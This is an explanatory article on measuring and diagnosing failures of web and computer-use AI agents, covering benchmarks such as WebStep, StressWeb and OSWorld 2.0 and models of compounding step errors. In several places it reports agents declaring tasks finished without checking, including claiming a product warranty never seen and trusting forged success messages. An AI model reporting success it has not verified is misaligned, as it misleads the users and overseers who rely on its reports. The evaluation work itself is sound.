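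In one of these premature runs, UI-TARS had to find the dress with the two-year warranty. It opened a plausible dress and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the specifications. It then stated that the dress had a two-year warranty, though it had not seen this on the page.

The point at which two runs separate isn't always decisive, because an agent that opens the wrong product can go back. With decoys in the list, it often has to open several products to find the right one, as WebStep's own reference solutions do. The separation is still a good place to start reading the trajectory, but to find where the agent lost the task, a tester would have to restart the agent several times from each of the states just before and just after the separation and see where its chance of success drops.

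### Scoring the stages of one decision

A tester can divide a single decision into stages, just as WebStep divides a whole run. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) does this with SeeAct on 490 recorded actions from Mind2Web. SeeAct splits a long page into sections. For each section separately, the model plans the next action in words and then grounds it in a page element. This can produce several candidate actions, so the agent finally chooses one.

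GPT-4o, the best of the six models, identified the right element in 70.2% of its plans, grounded the action correctly in 62.9% of cases and made the correct final choice in 54.3%. If these are three successive checkpoints, the conditional failure rates are roughly 30% for planning, 10% for grounding and 14% for the final choice. Planning was the weakest stage, and grounding, which gets much of the attention in single-action tests, was the strongest.

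One experiment shows why a developer can't predict the effect of a repair by multiplying the rates. When Röder and colleagues gave models a lettered list of elements to choose from, GPT-4o's grounding score rose from 62.9% to 69.6%, but its final score fell from 54.3% to 51.0%. The models tended to pick something plausible from the list in almost every section, even where no action was needed, so the last stage had more wrong proposals to reject. Across models, the final choice was right 73.1% of the time with two proposals and 56.0% with four.

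The models date from 2024, and the scores, like those of all replayed tests, count reasonable actions as errors when they differ from the recording. When the researchers classified the errors in one Gemini 1.5 Pro run by hand, 39.2% were reasonable actions of this kind, and another 11.4% applied the right filters in a different order or way. Errors of reasoning made up 21.5%, and 20.3% came from confusing similar elements on the page. The planning stage may therefore look worse than it is. The method also can't detect errors carried over from earlier steps, because every step starts from a correct page.

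### The same task with one obstacle added

Creating difficulties on purpose is a more direct way to find a weakness. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks twice, first on the normal website and then with an added obstacle, such as a decoy record, a temporary server error or a false "Saved" message. The instruction and success conditions stayed the same. A competent user can notice each obstacle and work around it. The verifier checks the final data on the server, and a run also fails if the agent changed something it should have left alone.

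The September 2026 study tested six models in the browser-use harness. On average, they completed about 56% of the normal tasks and 33% of those with an obstacle, a drop of 22.9 points. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's completion rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt. When they repeated the same task immediately afterwards, the gap narrowed to 5.7 points.

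Yin and colleagues also report that, on average, an agent failed with the obstacle on 49.4% of the tasks it had completed without one. This figure is harder to interpret than the average drop, because agents sometimes fail a task they completed before even when nothing has changed. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 156 tasks with the obstacle that it had completed on the normal site, and completed about 13 that it had failed there. An obstacle hardly ever helps, so most of those 13 are probably luck. Chance must have caused some of the 156 failures too, but there are far too many for it to be the main explanation.

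The size of the drop depended on what the agent had to do to recover. It averaged about 33 points both when the agent had to notice that a route was blocked and go back, and when it had to check that a change had taken effect. The drop was only about 7 points when the agent had to find a different way of doing something, but agents already did poorly on those tasks without an obstacle, so their scores had less room to fall.

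The most damaging type of obstacle was a forged success message, where the site reports that a change has gone through but nothing changes on the server. The six agents failed 70% of the runs with this obstacle. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false message, and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

In 75% of the failed runs that Yin and colleagues classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The share falls to about two-thirds if it includes the runs that fitted no category, nearly all of them by the two Claude models. When an agent declared a run with an obstacle finished, the run had failed in 54% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. These rates show how readily the agents rely on a message on the screen, but they don't apply to ordinary websites, which rarely confirm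 changes they haven't made.

*StressWeb*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to different stages of the agent's work. It has 149 tasks on 10 websites, and its verifier checks for checkpoints after every action. Eight models passed about 54% of the checkpoints on the normal sites:

| Change to the website | Stage it affects | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra and misleading page code | Perception | 49.8% |
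| Distorted layout | Perception | 45.8% |
| Clicks and entries that fail at random | Execution | 46.1% |
| Pop-up windows | Execution | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | Choice of action | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | Choice of action | 26.2% |

The agents coped fairly well with ugly pages, but badly with buttons that didn't work as expected. Without the notice, a single click only selected the button, and many agents kept repeating it. Their average run took between 82 and 98 of the 100 permitted steps, so many runs must have reached the limit. People passed every checkpoint in an average of 7.7 steps. Few real websites ask for a double click, so we can infer little about everyday use from the size of the drop. The agents' failure to try something else after several useless clicks is more worrying, because ordinary sites also have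 controls that don't respond as expected.

False reports of completion increased as well. Even on the normal sites, agents claimed more successes than they achieved. On the changed sites, Bai and colleagues found up to 5.3 claimed successes for every real one.

Adding an obstacle gives much stronger evidence about why an agent fails than a table of checkpoints does, because the rest of the task stays the same. It shows what can make an agent fail, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. An agent may handle forged success messages very badly but hardly ever meet one. A developer would therefore start with the conditional failure rates from ordinary runs, which show where the agent does fail, and then add obstacles at the weakest checkpoint to find out why it fails there.

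### Breakdowns that recur

The most consistent failure is finishing without checking the result. It occurred with the date of the bill in SaaS-Bench, with the dress in WebStep, and in most of the failed runs with obstacles. It occurs in more than one harness and on more than one kind of website. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than the spring 2026 models, made the same kind of false report on WebPageBench.

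Having the agent reopen the saved record before it reports success would have exposed the wrong date and the forged success messages. It wouldn't have been enough for the wrong customer, because Opus 4.6 did open a report afterwards and still didn't catch the error. The agent also has to compare a specific field with the instruction, in that case the customer's type or exact name.

Agents also repeatedly work on the wrong object, such as a decoy product, a personal customer record instead of a company's, or the wrong one of two similar buttons. These mistakes tend to happen early and look like progress, and the task can then fail even if every later action is correct. In a final-state benchmark they appear as a series of late failures, so a developer who sees many missing records at the end of a task should first check what the agent selected at the beginning.

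Trouble with operating the page depends much more on the set-up. Yin and colleagues also tested three models that worked from screenshots alone. In 57% of these models' classified failures, the agent never declared the task finished and was mostly repeating the same action, compared with 7% for the six agents that received the page as text. WebStep's small agents, which also work from screenshots, sometimes reached the right page and then clicked beside the button. Better grounding would help such agents, and so might a larger button or a numbered list of elements. For agents that already operate the page reliably, the same improvement would probably change little, because they usually fail by stopping before the work is done.

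## Why good single steps can add up to failed tasks

A whole task counts as a success only if every part of it is right, so an agent can pass most checkpoints and still fail most tasks. In the laptop order, the conditional pass rates at the four checkpoints multiplied to a success rate of 27%. Suppose now that a task has *N* checkpoints and the agent passes each one with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others. It passes the first two with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p*³, and all of them with probability

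P(success) = *p<sup>N</sup>*.

Shi and colleagues use this formula to explain why agents complete so few tasks on SaaS-Bench. With *p* = 0.95 and 12 checkpoints, the task success rate is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.54. An agent that fails one checkpoint in twenty therefore fails nearly half of its tasks. To complete 90% of its tasks, it would need a checkpoint pass rate of 0.9<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 0.991.

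Solving the formula for *N* gives the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*). For *s* = 0.5:

| Pass rate per step | Success over 12 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 54% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 89% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw attention to the last two rows. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent manage tasks ten times as long, but the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps, where a few labelling errors could hide it.

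### Checking the formula against SaaS-Bench

Claude Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 43.9% on SaaS-Bench. If that is *p*, and a typical task has 12 checkpoints, the formula gives a success rate of 0.439<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.005%. At that rate, the model would need to run the whole benchmark about 180 times to complete one task. It actually completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%) in a single run.

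Shi and colleagues call near-zero success on such tasks "a mathematical inevitability", but the real success rate is more than 700 times what their formula gives. The partial score is weighted, so it isn't exactly a pass rate, but the weighting can't explain a gap this large.

Uneven difficulty across tasks can produce a moderate checkpoint pass rate and a low task success rate. Suppose each task has 12 checkpoints, and the agent has a 98% chance of passing each one in 5% of the tasks and a 41% chance in the rest. Its average pass rate is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.41, or 44%. Its success rate is 0.05 × 0.98<sup>12</sup> + 0.95 × 0.41<sup>12</sup>, or about 3.9%, and nearly all of that comes from the few easy tasks. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to the data, and other mixes of easy and hard tasks could give similar rates.

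One such mixture uses figures from the benchmark, where average scores fell from 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27% on tasks with at least 18. If half the tasks had six checkpoints and a pass rate of 65%, and the other half had 18 and a pass rate of 27%, the average would be 46% and the success rate 3.8%. So there is good evidence that difficulty varies, but the two overall scores don't show how it varies. For tasks with the same number of checkpoints and the same average pass rate, differences in difficulty can only raise the success rate above *p<sup>N</sup>*.

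Checkpoints within a task also tend to fail together. When Opus 4.6 created the wrong type of customer, that one mistake made it fail five checkpoints. If five checkpoints all depend on one choice that the agent gets right 90% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong, the agent passes all five in 90% of runs. The formula would give 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

A developer who calculates a success rate from an average partial score will therefore usually get a number that is much too low. An estimate based on isolated tests can be too high, because agents may do worse on the same work within a project, as they did on HandsOffBench.

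### Errors that the agent repairs

The formula also treats every error as fatal. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the effective pass rate per step is

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

If an agent has a step rate of 0.90 and repairs half of its errors, its effective step rate is 0.95. Its success rate on a 20-step task then rises from 0.12 without repairs to 0.36. If it repaired nine errors in ten, it would reach 0.82 at the same step rate of 0.90.

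A grounding score is a poor guide to success on whole tasks, partly because agents can repair some of their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. If it clicked that accurately on websites and any miss made the task fail, it would complete a 20-click task only 22% of the time. But an agent can usually correct a missed click with one extra action, so the errors that matter most are those it doesn't notice or can't undo.

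An attempted repair also has to work to count in the formula. The wrongly dated bill on SaaS-Bench counts as an unrepaired error because the agent's correction never took effect.

Agents seem to put little effort into repairs. *OSWorld 2.0* sorted its agents' activity into 15 kinds, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model. For Opus 4.7, recovery made up under 2% and repair about 3%. The agents in this analysis completed at most 14% of the tasks, so a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low shares.

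### A half-life for agents

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, because one agent may fill in a form with three actions and another with ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead uses the time a person needs to do the task. The data come from METR, which had agents attempt 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They aren't browser tasks, and Ord leaves open whether his model applies to other kinds of work.

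In Ord's model, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It gives every agent a half-life, *T*<sub>50</sub>, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

In the half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so an agent that completes a task half the time will complete one twice as long only a quarter of the time. High reliability is possible only on tasks much shorter than the half-life, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Tasks must be about a third of that length for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts 80% success on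 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People did better than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting errors, though Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

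Ord has since abandoned the constant-hazard model, concluding in a 2026 statement that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Hamilton's 2026 curve fits also suggest a declining hazard. Hamilton estimates a shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a declining one, at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

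Zhao replies that such curves can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because uneven difficulty produces the same shape. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. In the earlier example of simple and awkward shops, failure rates fell from checkpoint to checkpoint in the same way, because the runs that got far were mostly in simple shops.

### Running the same task several times

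Repeated runs can separate uneven difficulty from luck. Researchers summarise them in two ways. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that the agent completes in at least one of *k* runs, while success in all *k* runs, often written pass^*k*, is the share that it completes every time. If the agent's success rate on one task is *q* and the runs are independent, the two probabilities for that task are 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> and *q<sup>k</sup>*. Two agents with the same average can look completely different:

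| Agent | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester should calculate these figures task by task, because applying the formulas to the overall 50% would give the first row for both agents. With more than *k* runs per task, the tester can average over every choice of *k* runs. For example, if three of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in three of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate for success in both runs is 30%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%, and this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

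Shi and colleagues ran four models three times on SaaS-Bench and report that scores rose by roughly 8 points from one attempt to three. They call the measure pass@k, but it is the average of each task's best partial score, so the gain doesn't mean that the agents completed 8% more tasks.

The best of three varying scores is always higher than their average. If an agent's scores on one task are normally distributed, the best of three lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 8 points implies a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points. That much variation makes a single run unreliable, but it is small compared with the gap between a partial score of 44% and a finished task. Shi and colleagues conclude that unstable execution causes many of the failures. It probably causes some, but most of the shortfall remains after three attempts.

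Which measure is useful depends on whether someone can discard bad attempts. A person looking for a cheap flight can run the agent three times and keep the best answer, so pass@3 is a fair measure. An agent that orders laptops unsupervised has to be right every time, and repeated attempts could place duplicate orders.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a given length as in one run at twice that length, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The length at which an agent succeeds in all of four runs half the time should then be a quarter of its ordinary half-life. Merlet Echavarría's 2026 analysis, which Zhao cites, found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.33 in one release of METR's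 data and 2.39 in another.

Repeated runs agree with each other more often than they would under a constant hazard. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty, which would make the hazard appear to fall steeply in the overall curve. The apparent hazard falls less steeply than that, so the hazard within a task may be rising.

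For five leading models in the older release, Zhao rejects a constant or falling average hazard, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Runs launched together might also have similar results because they shared a faulty server, so Zhao compares runs from different batches. Human time may also be only a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this on a large scale, neither a falling nor a rising hazard is well established.

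### How earlier errors affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that they could score every step. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps incorrectly.

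All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of remaining error-free by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

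To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the share of wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record did some harm. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters, largely avoided this and were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made next, and greater size didn't help. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

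Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the record leaves out their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more within one turn. The researchers gave models many words to add up at once and required 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words without reasoning, while Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176 with reasoning.

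The experiment tested 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also report self-conditioning on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Most strong web agents now reason before they act, so errors in the record probably mislead them less than this experiment suggests. But reasoning doesn't change the state of the website. If the cart wrongly contains a black laptop, the agent still has to notice and replace it.

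### From 30 tool calls to 318

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, tests agents on much longer tasks than the first OSWorld. Its 108 tasks use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, such as an email service, a bank and a reimbursement portal. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, up from two minutes.

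At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the first version.

Whether a constant hazard can explain that drop depends on how we measure length. The new tasks are 10.6 times as long in tool calls, which predicts a success rate of 0.835<sup>10.6</sup>, or 15%. They are 48 times as long in human time, which predicts 0.02%. The 15% prediction is fairly close to the actual rate, but this may well be luck, since much more than length changed between the two versions.

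The new tasks involve 2.44 applications on average, up from 1.35. In 43 of them, the agent must find information that the instruction doesn't mention, such as an employee number in an old report. In ten, the situation changes while the agent is working. For example, in a purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule and a later message changes the budget. Six tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. The agent must also pass about 27 checkpoints per task, whereas most tasks in the first version had a single goal.

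A correctly aimed click can still miss if the page changes after the agent takes its screenshot. On one booking site, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. The agent locates the ad's close button correctly in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A test like ScreenSpot can't detect this problem because it uses static screenshots.

Results within the benchmark also suggest that task length only partly explains the failures. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average partial score below 30%. The step limit doesn't seem to explain the failures, at least for GPT-5.5, which completed about the same share of tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

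Scores have risen quickly since June. The table combines the June result with figures from a tracker by Steel.dev and from Vellum, a software company that reproduces Anthropic's September results:

| Agent | Tested by | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's makers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
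| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The benchmark's makers revised the tasks and grading in August, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. Opus 5 appears twice, with completion rates eight points apart. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks completed in full, so the same agent can score near 100% on one site and below 50% on the other. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, but that is a partial score on the subset of tasks that run offline.

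From the first row to the last, the partial score rose by a factor of 1.4 and the completion rate doubled. The independence formula correctly predicts that small gains at each checkpoint lead to larger gains in finished tasks, but the completion rate it predicts is again far off. With 27 checkpoints and a pass rate of 77.9%, the formula predicts that Fable 5.1 would complete about one task in a thousand, but it completed more than four in ten.

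The formula also shows why it matters which of the two scores a benchmark reports. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports a score of 75.7% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones. The formula implies that the agent passes about 97% of subgoals if 75.7% is the share of whole tasks completed, but completes only about 8% of tasks if 75.7% is the share of subgoals passed.
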